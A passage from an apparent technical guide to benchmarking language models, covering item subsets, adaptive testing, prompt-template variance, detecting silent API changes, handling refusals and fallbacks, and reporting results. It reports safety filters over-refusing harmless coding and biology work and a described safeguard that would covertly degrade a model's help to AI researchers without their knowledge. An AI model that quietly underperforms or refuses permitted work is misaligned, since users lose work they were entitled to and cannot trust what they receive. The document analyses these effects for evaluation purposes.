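$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_j$ is its discrimination, which controls how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. With $a_j = 1.5$, a model of ability 1 has an 82% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and an 18% chance on one of difficulty 2.

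Software estimates each item's parameters from a table of earlier models' right and wrong answers. The tinyBenchmarks method then groups items with similar parameters and picks the item nearest the centre of each group. One version combines the new model's results on those items with predictions for the items it wasn't tested on.

Both methods need item-level results from earlier models on the whole benchmark. They also assume that the new model will behave like the earlier ones.

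### What happens when the new model is stronger

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested that assumption in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, using 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models. In one test, they split the models into "old" and "new" at random. In the other, the old models were the weaker half and the new ones were the top 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for 50, 100 and 200 items.

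| Method | Similar models: 50 | 100 | 200 | Stronger models: 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Random items, regression on old models' scores | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| Anchor points, weighted average | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks, combined version | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 |

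With 50 items, regression cuts the error by more than a third for similar models. For stronger models, its error is about three times that of a plain average, and adding items barely helps. The tinyBenchmarks method does much better than regression on these stronger models, but still slightly worse than the plain average.

For similar models, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt report an average error of 2.9 points for regression with 50 items, compared with 3.3 for a plain average of 100. This contradicts their statement that random sampling beats every other method if it gets twice as many items, even for similar models. The statement does hold for stronger models, which are usually the ones an evaluator of closed models cares about.

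A new model may be stronger than earlier models or come from a different family. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) tests these two cases separately, using results from 30 earlier models to choose 10% of each benchmark. Its best method picks items whose results predict the full score well but overlap little with one another.

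| Models tested | Best method | tinyBenchmarks | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the 30 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| From a family not among the 30 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| The top 30%, with the 30 drawn from the bottom half | 10.5 | 3.7 | 3.1 |

Evaluating models from a new family made little difference, but evaluating stronger models increased the best method's error sevenfold. That method also ranked the strongest models less accurately than random sampling did, with a rank correlation with the full benchmark (Kendall's tau) of 0.51 compared with 0.76.

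Ling and colleagues got worse results for new model families, with an average error of 2.2 points for tinyBenchmarks and 2.0 for random sampling. One likely reason is that their main experiments used only five earlier models, and they found that such methods improve with more models.

Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026) disagree with the sceptics. In *BayesAME*, they report that several methods reliably beat a random average in experiments that include models outside the range of the earlier ones. Their own method adds items until the estimate has settled and its uncertainty is below a limit the evaluator sets. But it chooses items at random whenever many of them have identical records among the earlier models. Right-or-wrong results from five earlier models can produce at most $2^5 = 32$ different records, so any benchmark of ordinary size would trigger this rule. The gain would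 then come from how the method combines the results rather than which items it picks.

#### Ranking models with very few items

*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measured how far apart two models' scores must be for a subset to put them in the same order as the full benchmark at least 80% of the time. With 10 MMLU items, the gap had to be 20 points for random sampling, 12.5 for tinyBenchmarks and about 3 for anchor points, the best method at that size. Random sampling became competitive at around 250 items, and with 500 items it and tinyBenchmarks both needed a gap of 2 points. Anchor points did worst at 1,000 items.

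Getting the order right 80% of the time is a much lower standard than statistical significance. If two models disagree on 18% of items, a 500-item test can reliably detect only gaps of about 5 points or more. Ten anchor points may be useful for discarding weak candidates, but they are too few to support a published ranking of close ones.

#### Checking a random subset with cheap models

Ling and colleagues' own method, BestRand, uses other models more cautiously. The evaluator draws a random pool four times as large as the planned subset and runs five cheap models on it. The evaluator then draws 128 random subsets from the pool and keeps the one on which the cheap models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool.

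In tests with stronger, weaker, newer or unfamiliar models, BestRand's error averaged 1.7 points, compared with 1.95 for random sampling. A small random subset would need about a third more items to match BestRand.

Whether BestRand saves money depends on the prices. If the cheap models cost one fortieth as much as Claude Opus 5.5, their 1,000 calls for 50 documents of 512,000 tokens would cost about $52. A third more items would cost about $35 for each model tested at Opus's price, so BestRand would save money once the evaluator tests two such models.

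*Scales++* (2025) selects items by the mental skills they require, not by older models' results, so it can be used on a benchmark that nobody has run yet. It reports an average error of 3.2 points using 0.25% of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of several benchmarks.

### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test chooses each item based on the model's answers so far, as some computerised school exams do. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, estimate the model's ability after every answer and then pick the unused item with the most information about that ability:

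$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\,P_j(\theta)\,(1-P_j(\theta)).$$

An item gives the most information when the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. For a model of ability 1 and items with $a_j = 1.5$, an item of difficulty 1 gives about 23 times as much information as one of difficulty −2, which the model would get right 99% of the time.

Hofmann and colleagues fitted the item parameters to 102 models and tested the method on partly trained versions of six open models. They ranked the versions on one benchmark and checked how well these ranks predicted those on another benchmark of the same skill. With 10 items, the predictions were off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for random items. With 500 items, the difference was small (8.3 and 9.1). A 100-item adaptive test on MMLU also contained fewer mislabelled items, with an average of 0.01 compared with 0.75 for a random test.

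The method works less well for a model stronger than all 102 earlier models. Items that none of those models solved all get the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model soon reaches these items, and the test doesn't separate the moderately hard ones from the nearly impossible ones. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the item parameters regularly. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shrinking benchmarks, gives similar advice for any subset chosen using older models' results.

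Adaptive testing also has drawbacks that these error figures don't reflect. Each model answers different items, so the evaluator loses the precision of a paired comparison. Each request also depends on the previous answer, so the evaluator can't submit the whole test as one half-price batch, which would cover 200 randomly chosen items for the price of 100 adaptive ones.

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two further developments of the approach. One is ATLAS, an adaptive test that needed far fewer items and still estimated ability precisely. The other is a study of medical knowledge with 38 models. The method that *Joint Estimation* itself proposes also uses the probabilities models assign to answers, which a text-only API does not return.

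### Sharpening an estimate with cheap signals

Marking the replies is sometimes the expensive part. Suppose a model has answered 1,000 open-ended questions, but experts can mark only 100 replies, chosen at random. An AI judge can mark all 1,000 cheaply but makes some mistakes. The experts find that 70% of their 100 replies are right. The judge accepts 80% of the same 100 but only 76% of all 1,000, which suggests that the experts' sample was a little easier than average.

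A control variate uses this difference to correct the experts' figure:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_{\text{marked}} - \beta\,(\bar S_{\text{marked}} - \bar S_{\text{all}}),$$

where $Y$ is the expert's mark, $S$ is the judge's, and $\beta$ is a weight estimated from the replies that have both. With $\beta = 0.8$, the estimate is $70 - 0.8 \times (80-76) = 66.8\%$. The basic form of prediction-powered inference sets $\beta$ to 1, which gives 66%. A judge that is too generous everywhere does no harm, because its average error cancels in the subtraction.

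Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, extend the idea to separate scores for each subject or difficulty level. They combine several signals, including judges' scores, the model's stated confidence and disagreement between judge prompts. If experts mark a share $\pi$ of the replies and the signals explain a share $R^2$ of the variation in their marks, the gain in efficiency is

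$$\frac{1}{1-(1-\pi)R^2}.$$

With $\pi = 0.1$ and $R^2 = 0.5$, 100 marks are equivalent to about 182. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues report gains of 2.73 to 11.03 times across eight benchmarks. By this formula, an elevenfold gain would require signals that explain more than 90% of the variation, which an ordinary judge is unlikely to provide.

These signals reduce the amount of marking but not the number of replies to generate, because the judge needs a reply to every question. They save nothing on multiple-choice tests, where a fixed rule marks the answers for free.

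#### Using other models' results as the signal

If the signal is other models' results on each item, an expensive new model doesn't have to answer every item. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt use augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW). They run the new model on a random subset and fit a regression that predicts its result on each item from the older models' results. They then use the predictions for the remaining items to adjust the subset's average, much as the judge's marks were used above.

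With 50 items, AIPW reduced the average error from 4.8 to 3.3 points for similar models and from 4.6 to 4.0 for stronger ones. With 200 items and stronger models, the improvement almost disappeared. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao also found AIPW the most accurate method for stronger models, with an error of 2.9 points compared with 3.1 for random sampling, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

AIPW suits a design like that of LEAPS, which uses 300 items per dataset for open-weight models and 50 for closed ones. If predictions based on the open-weight results had a correlation of 0.6 with the closed model's actual results, they would reduce the variance by up to $0.6^2/(1+50/300) \approx 31\%$ at no extra cost. The open-weight results have to come from the same items at the same input length.

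#### Skipping marks that cancel

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, save marking by not marking replies that are exactly the same from both models, since those marks cancel out of the difference between the models' scores. They compared each of two small open-weight models with an updated version of itself. Skipping these replies removed 55.8% of the marks for one and 90.1% for the other, even after they had reused marks for duplicate replies.

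Every model still has to generate every reply. The savings also came from a sampling method that makes the versions' replies match as often as possible. This method needs the probability of each complete reply under both models, which closed models don't provide. Two unrelated models rarely write the same paragraph by chance, so an evaluator comparing them would save very little.

### Which methods work without logprobs

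| Method | What it needs besides the tested model's answers | Works with a text-only model? |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset | Nothing | Yes |
| Stratified subset | Subject or difficulty labels | Yes |
| Anchor points | Older models' results; the original version uses their confidence | Yes, using right-or-wrong results |
| tinyBenchmarks, Fluid Benchmarking | Older models' right and wrong answers | Yes |
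| BestRand | Five cheap models' results on a pool of items | Yes |
| BayesAME | Older models' full results | Yes, but it is much more accurate with log-likelihoods |
| *Joint Estimation* | Answer probabilities | Not the full method |
| AIPW | Other models' results on every item | Yes |
| Control variates with an AI judge | The tested model's reply to every item | Yes |
| Skipping marks, with matched sampling | Probabilities of complete replies | No |

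### Prompt wording as a second sample

An evaluator who uses one template tests only one of many reasonable wordings. Sorokovikova and colleagues made only small changes to their prompts, yet Llama 3.1 8B's scores on generated answers had a standard deviation of about 2 points. Some effects are larger. A placeholder letter ruined Gemma-4's score in the cybersecurity audit, and the rankings of Norwegian models reversed between set-ups, though those set-ups differed in more than wording.

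If $N$ items each use one of $T$ templates, the variance of a model's score is approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{\tau^2}{T},$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across templates. More items reduce only the first part. The table shows 95% intervals for a model with 70% accuracy and $\tau$ = 2 points.

| Items | Interval that ignores wording | Actual uncertainty, one template | Actual uncertainty, ten templates |
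|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.0 | ±9.8 | ±9.1 |
| 2,000 | ±2.0 | ±4.4 | ±2.4 |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 | ±4.0 | ±1.5 |

With 10,000 items and one template, the evaluator would publish an interval of ±0.9 points, but another reasonable wording could easily move the score by 2 or 3 points. The interval is correct for the wording tested, but few readers are interested in the score for a single wording.

#### Spreading items over templates

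The design in the ten-template column needs no extra calls, because each item still runs once. The evaluator divides the items at random into ten groups and gives each group its own template. Every model must get the same template for the same item, so the comparison stays paired.

Running every item with every template is much less efficient than running more items with one template each. With the variances from the previous section (0.10 between items and 0.11 within), 200 items in all ten templates take 2,000 calls and give an interval of about ±4.8 points. Running 2,000 different items, each in one of the ten templates, takes the same number of calls and gives ±2.4.

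The templates should differ in wording and layout, such as whether the instruction comes before or after the question. Whether the model may reason and how many worked examples it gets should stay the same across templates, because changing either changes the test. Each template also needs a short pilot with every model, since a faulty template may affect only some models.

The groups also give a simple standard error that accounts for variation in both items and wording. Suppose model A leads model B by 5, 1, 7, 3, 6, −1, 4, 8, 2 and 5 points in ten groups of 200 items. The mean is 4.0 and the standard deviation is 2.8, so the standard error is $2.8/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.88$. With only ten groups, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.26 instead of 1.96, which gives 2.0 to 6.0 points. If the models disagree on 18% of items, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.0 between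 groups, so the observed 2.8 is no sign that A's lead depends on the template.

An average over templates doesn't show how badly a model does with an unlucky wording. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu et al., 2024) introduces PromptEval, which estimates the whole range of scores across templates. It runs a small share of the possible item-template pairs, then fits a model similar to those used in item response theory to predict the rest. On MMLU, it estimated the spread of scores across 100 templates with as many calls as two single-template runs. It needs only right-or-wrong results from the model under test, so it works through a text-only API.

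### Dividing a fixed number of calls

The evaluator should run every available item once before running any item twice, and spread the items over several templates from the start. For a comparison of two models, let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the gap between them across templates and $d$ the share of items on which they disagree. Wording and item choice contribute equally to the uncertainty when

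$$T = \frac{N\tau^2}{d}.$$

Using about three times as many templates as the formula gives makes wording a minor part of the total variance. With 1,560 items, $\tau$ = 2 points and $d$ = 0.18, the formula gives 3.5 templates, so ten are enough. The test can then reliably detect gaps as small as 3.5 points, compared with 6.4 points for a single template.

A small pilot can't measure $\tau$ well, so most evaluators will need a default number of templates. Ten are reasonable for a thousand calls or more, and three to five for a smaller run. If calls remain after every item has run once, the second pass should give each item a different template, so that each extra call serves as both a repeat and a test of wording.

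| Situation | Plan for each model |
|---|---|
| 50 calls, 300 long documents available | 50 random documents, 5 templates with 10 documents each |
| 1,500 calls, 14,042 short items available | 1,500 random items, 10 templates with 150 items each |
| 2,000 calls, only 1,000 items available | Every item twice, with two different templates |
| $104 for 512,000-token documents, with cached prompts | 40 documents, each with 3 wordings placed after the document |

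## Keeping the run comparable and reporting it

Even when the items, prompts and budget stay fixed, a provider can change a closed model between two runs, or halfway through one, without changing its name. Michaelov and colleagues call this the versioning problem. They also describe a credit assignment problem, which is that outsiders can't tell how much of a score comes from the language model itself and how much from hidden instructions, filters or search tools. An evaluator can't solve either problem, but can detect some changes and report exactly what ran and when.

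### What can change behind a model name

A provider may reuse an old model name for new weights. OpenAI offered GPT-4o in three dated versions, for example, and the default could change with each release. Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, performance at recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60%. A dated identifier is therefore safer than an undated name, but some models don't have one, such as Claude Fable 5, which AWS lists as `anthropic.claude-fable-5`.

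Hosts of open-weight models can also change which model they serve. In January 2026, Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, according to Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*. The company announced the switch, but an evaluator who missed the announcement could have tested the wrong model without noticing.

A model's filters can change even if its weights don't. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, withdrew it on 12 June and restored it on 1 July with a new cybersecurity filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new filter flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a further change on 7 August, which cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests.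 The name "Claude Fable 5" therefore covered at least three different systems within two months.

Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the June and July versions. On APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, the score fell by roughly 10 points to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss was in debugging tasks, where the score dropped from 69.67% to 50.33%. On a benchmark of professional-services work, the model solved 243 of 480 tasks in July, compared with 246 in June. This pattern is consistent with the new filter being the cause, but two sets of scores can't rule out other changes made at the same time.

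Some changes are not visible in the response. Anthropic's original system card for Fable 5, quoted by Willison (2026), described safeguards against using the model to develop competing ones. They would "limit effectiveness" by altering the prompt or the model's internal processing, without the user seeing it. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but an evaluator testing how well models do AI research would have been much more likely than an ordinary user to trigger them. After criticism, Anthropic announced on 11 June that it would make the safeguards visible, as Willison reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

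A model's output also depends on the hardware and software that run it, and on quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money. Providers of closed models rarely disclose these details. They also retire models. Nobody can now repeat the prime-number comparison on GPT-3.5, because OpenAI has withdrawn both versions.

Michaelov and colleagues would accept comparisons of closed models as whole products if providers let users choose an exact version, kept old versions available for a reasonable period and gave trustworthy assurances about both. They know of no provider that does all this. Even if one did, a comparison would show which product did better, but not why.

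### Detecting a change from text alone

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test of whether two sets of replies come from the same system. It needs only text. The evaluator collects about ten replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts, then does the same with the other system or with the same system at a later date. For every two replies to the same prompt, software counts the positions at which they have the same token. If $\bar k_{AA}$ and $\bar k_{BB}$ are the average counts within each set and $\bar k_{AB}$ is the average across the sets, the test statistic is

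$$\bar k_{AA} + \bar k_{BB} - 2\bar k_{AB}.$$

Suppose two 50-token replies match at 14 positions on average when both come from the June set, 14 when both come from the December set, and 11 when one comes from each. The statistic is $14 + 14 - 2 \times 11 = 6$. To test whether 6 is unusually large, the software shuffles the June and December labels among the replies to each prompt and recalculates the statistic many times. If 1% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the p-value is 0.01.

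Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had quantized or watermarked. (A watermark slightly biases the model's choice of words so that the provider can recognise the text later.) With ten replies per prompt, the median power was 77.4%, so the test typically missed about one change in four. It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It could detect light additional training, even when the researchers trained the model on code and tested it on Wikipedia text.

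They then tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024, using Meta's published weights as the reference. The test flagged 11 of them and cost less than $1 per endpoint. At the 5% significance level they used in their simulations, the test would flag only one or two by chance. Some endpoints were further from the reference than a different model would have been.

A closed model has no published weights to compare against, so the evaluator has to compare the API's replies with its earlier ones. The test can then show that the system changed, but not whether the first version was what the provider claimed. If tokens are unavailable, the evaluator can compare characters, but this makes quantization and watermarks harder to detect. Reasoning also raises the cost. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, the output for 250 replies of 50 tokens would cost $0.25, but Opus 5.5 always reasons first,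 and at 2,000 output tokens per reply the same set costs $10.

Chauvin and colleagues developed two methods that request only one token per call. Logprob Tracking follows the logprobs of the first token after a short prompt, averaged because they vary slightly between identical requests. Hourly checks of GPT-4.1 cost $0.14 a year, but few of the strongest closed models still return logprobs.

Their second method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), uses only text. It tries thousands of short inputs at a low temperature and keeps those for which the first token varies, which means that two tokens are almost tied. If the model's scores for the two tokens differ by $\Delta$, the first wins with probability

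$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

at temperature $T$. When the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If an update moves them apart by 0.2, the probability rises only to 55% at temperature 1, but to 88% at temperature 0.1. A few samples of each input can therefore reveal a very small change.

Chauvin reports that both methods found undisclosed changes in commercial APIs. But B3IT doesn't suit Claude Fable 5, which fixes the temperature at 1 and always reasons before it answers. Model Equality Testing is more practical for models like this.

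Any of these tests can detect a change too small to affect a benchmark score. A positive result is a reason to rerun some benchmark items, but it doesn't prove that the published score is wrong.

### Scheduling the run

The evaluator should send each item to all the models before moving on to the next. If one model runs on Monday and another on Friday, the evaluator is comparing the models as they were on different days. The evaluator should also put the items in random order. Then, if a model changes halfway through, the items it has already answered are a random half of the test, and the evaluator can still compare the models on them. If the items were sorted by task, the change would look like a weakness in the later tasks.

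Caching and batching save money, but each needs a small adjustment. Questions that share a cached document should stay together, with the documents in random order. Batches for all the models should go out at the same time.

Running a small fixed set of items at the start and again at the end directly checks whether scores have shifted. Replies vary even when the model stays the same, so the evaluator should run the set twice at the start to see how many results change by chance. Suppose 8 of 100 results change between the first two runs, but 21 change between the start and the end, 17 of them from right to wrong. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.007 for the 17-to-4 split, so the model or something around it has probably changed.

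This check detects only large changes. If 10% of results normally change between runs, a check with 100 items can reliably detect a shift of about 8.5 points or more. Adding Model Equality Testing improves the chance of detecting smaller changes.

The evaluator should save every request, its time, and the complete response. Once the provider retires the model, these files are the only evidence left of how it answered. For open-weight models, the evaluator should record where and when they downloaded the weights, keep a copy if possible, and list the software and hardware used.

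### Refused and substituted answers

Safety filters can change which items a model answers. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, six recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, have filters that can decline a request. Through the API, another model answers a declined request only if the evaluator has set up a fallback. With Anthropic's server-side fallback, the response names the model that answered. Anthropic's own apps switch models by default and label the reply.

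Several details can catch an evaluator out:

- After a fallback, the API remembers for about an hour which model served that conversation and sends later requests straight to it. It recognises the conversation by its opening text, so a second repeat of the same item might never reach the model under test.
- Prompts that tell Claude to write out its reasoning in a set format, such as a scratchpad section before the answer, can trigger a refusal. Many benchmark prompts do this. The multiple-choice prompt recommended earlier only permits reasoning, which should be safer, but the pilot should check.
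- The stop reason doesn't show every refusal. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists two others: an error code when the input fails a validation check, and a refusal that the model writes as ordinary text.
- Evaluation software may hide refusals. Inspect is the evaluation tool of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a refused item typically scores zero in Inspect, "indistinguishable from a genuine failure". An option called `fail_on_refusal` raises an error instead.
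- Inspect ignores the fallback setting in batch mode. A half-price batch may therefore contain refusals where the full-price run would contain another model's answers.

How the evaluator counts refusals can change a model's score and rank. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch newsletter, reports two results from the testing company Vals AI for Fable 5 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures.

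Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail about another test, SRE Bench, to calculate a third kind of score. Fallback models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The published percentages imply 60 successes, 28 of them without help.

| Counting rule | Successes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, with help from fallback models | 60 of 262 | 22.9% |
| Tasks with help count as failures | 28 of 262 | 10.7% |
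| Only tasks without help | 28 of 67 | 41.8% |

The last score would be a fair estimate for the whole benchmark only if the filters blocked tasks at random, which is unlikely. LatchBio tested Fable 5.1 on biology tasks and found that it almost always refused work on pathogens but never refused tasks about model organisms such as zebrafish. On one benchmark, it answered only 7 of 100 tasks. The refusal rate also depended on the software around the model. On another benchmark, it was 49.3% with one agent program and 16.8% with a different one.

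Published fallback rates can be hard to compare when they use different units. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks on about 8% of tasks for Fable 5, but for Fable 5.1 it reported that fallback models produced about 4% of output tokens. These figures don't show that fallbacks became half as common.

#### How dropping refusals can change the leader

Suppose two models take a test with 800 general questions and 200 biology questions. Model A answers every question and gets 80% of the general questions and 50% of the biology questions right. Model B gets 78% of the general questions right but refuses 160 of the biology questions. Both models get half of the other 40 biology questions right. In the last row, a fallback model answers the 160 refused questions and gets 104 right.

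| Treatment of B's refusals | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them from B's score only | 740 of 1,000 (74.0%) | 644 of 840 (76.7%) | B |
| Count them as wrong | 740 of 1,000 (74.0%) | 644 of 1,000 (64.4%) | A |
| Use only questions both models answered | 660 of 840 (78.6%) | 644 of 840 (76.7%) | A |
| Let the fallback model answer | 740 of 1,000 (74.0%) | 748 of 1,000 (74.8%) | B |

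Model B isn't better than A at either subject. It leads in the first row only because it skipped most of the harder questions, and in the last row because another model answered those questions.

When comparing the models' abilities, the evaluator should treat refused and substituted answers as missing data, compare the models on the questions both answered, and state which subjects that leaves out. If B had answered all 160 refused questions, its score could have been anywhere from 64.4% to 80.4%, so the evaluator can't rank the two on the full test. For someone choosing a product, refusals should count as wrong. A score with the fallback turned on is also useful to them, but the table should name both the model and its fallback.

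Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) handled missing answers well in *One Thousand and One Pairs*. They gave models whole novels and asked them to judge 1,001 pairs of claims, one true and one false in each pair. Two Gemini models refused in about 48% of cases, probably because of copyright, and some novels were too long for other models. The six closed models each labelled between 514 and 937 pairs, but only 354 pairs had labels from all six.

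Karpinska and colleagues reported each model's score on the pairs it labelled and on the 354 shared pairs. The six models ranked in the same order on both sets, with GPT-4o first at 55.8% and 58.2% respectively. The missing answers therefore didn't affect the ranking on the shared pairs, but these cover only novels that were short enough for every model and that Gemini accepted.

### What to report

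The table shows a report for an invented comparison of a closed model, A, with an open-weight model, B. It uses the ten-template result from the previous section.

| Report | Example |
|---|---|
| Model identifiers and dates | A: exact name sent and name returned, 9 to 11 November 2026. B: version of the weights and download date, run on the same days |
| Access level | A: text only. B: weights |
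| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort and generation limit for each model |
| Scoring method | Generated answers for both; B's likelihood score in a separate column |
| Tasks not run, and why | Perplexity: A returns no log-likelihoods. Twelve tasks with 512,000-token inputs: about $1,253 for A |
| Items, repeats and templates | 2,000 random MMLU questions (numbers published), one reply each, ten templates |
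| Extraction rule | Last "Answer:" line; a second rule for 1.1% of A's replies and 2.4% of B's |
| Cut-off replies | A: 0.2%. B: 0.4% |
| Refusals and substitutions | A: 1.5% refused, counted as wrong; no fallback. B: none |
| Difference and interval | A ahead by 4.0 points, 95% interval 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Check for changes | 100 items at the start and end; no significant change in either model |
| Cost | A: $83. B: $12 of rented computing |
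| Files | Prompts, raw replies and marks for every item |

With these results, it would be easy to write:

> Model A beats model B, which shows that closed models are still ahead in knowledge and reasoning.

But the evaluator tested one model of each type on one benchmark over three days. A claim that the results support is:

> From 9 to 11 November 2026, model A, used through its provider's API, scored 4.0 points higher than model B on 2,000 MMLU questions (95% interval 2.0 to 6.0). Both models wrote their answers, and refusals counted as wrong. The comparison did not include long documents.

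### Questions for a published comparison

Readers can often spot a flawed comparison from its main table alone. Each sign below is a reason to check the methods section, not proof of an error.

| Question | Warning sign in the table |
|---|---|
| Which version ran, and when? | A product name with no dated identifier or test date |
| Did one method score every model? | `acc_norm` or "log-likelihood" beside the open-weight models, and closed models that return only text |
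| Did every model run every task? | A dash in a row that still has an overall average |
| Did every model answer the same items? | Different totals, such as 344 of 617 in one row and 463 of 937 in another |
| Did the named model write the answers? | High scores in biology or cybersecurity for a model that often refuses such questions, with no fallback rate |
| Could the software read the replies? | A strong model that scores near zero or below guessing |
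| Were the inputs equally long? | "128K" beside some models and "512K" beside others |
| Is the gap larger than chance would explain? | Scores to two decimal places, with no number of items and no interval on the difference |
| What do the error bars cover? | "Three runs" as the only explanation, or bars of zero width |
| Would another prompt give the same order? | A single template and a lead of a point or two |
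| Can anyone check the result? | A retired model and no link to the raw replies |
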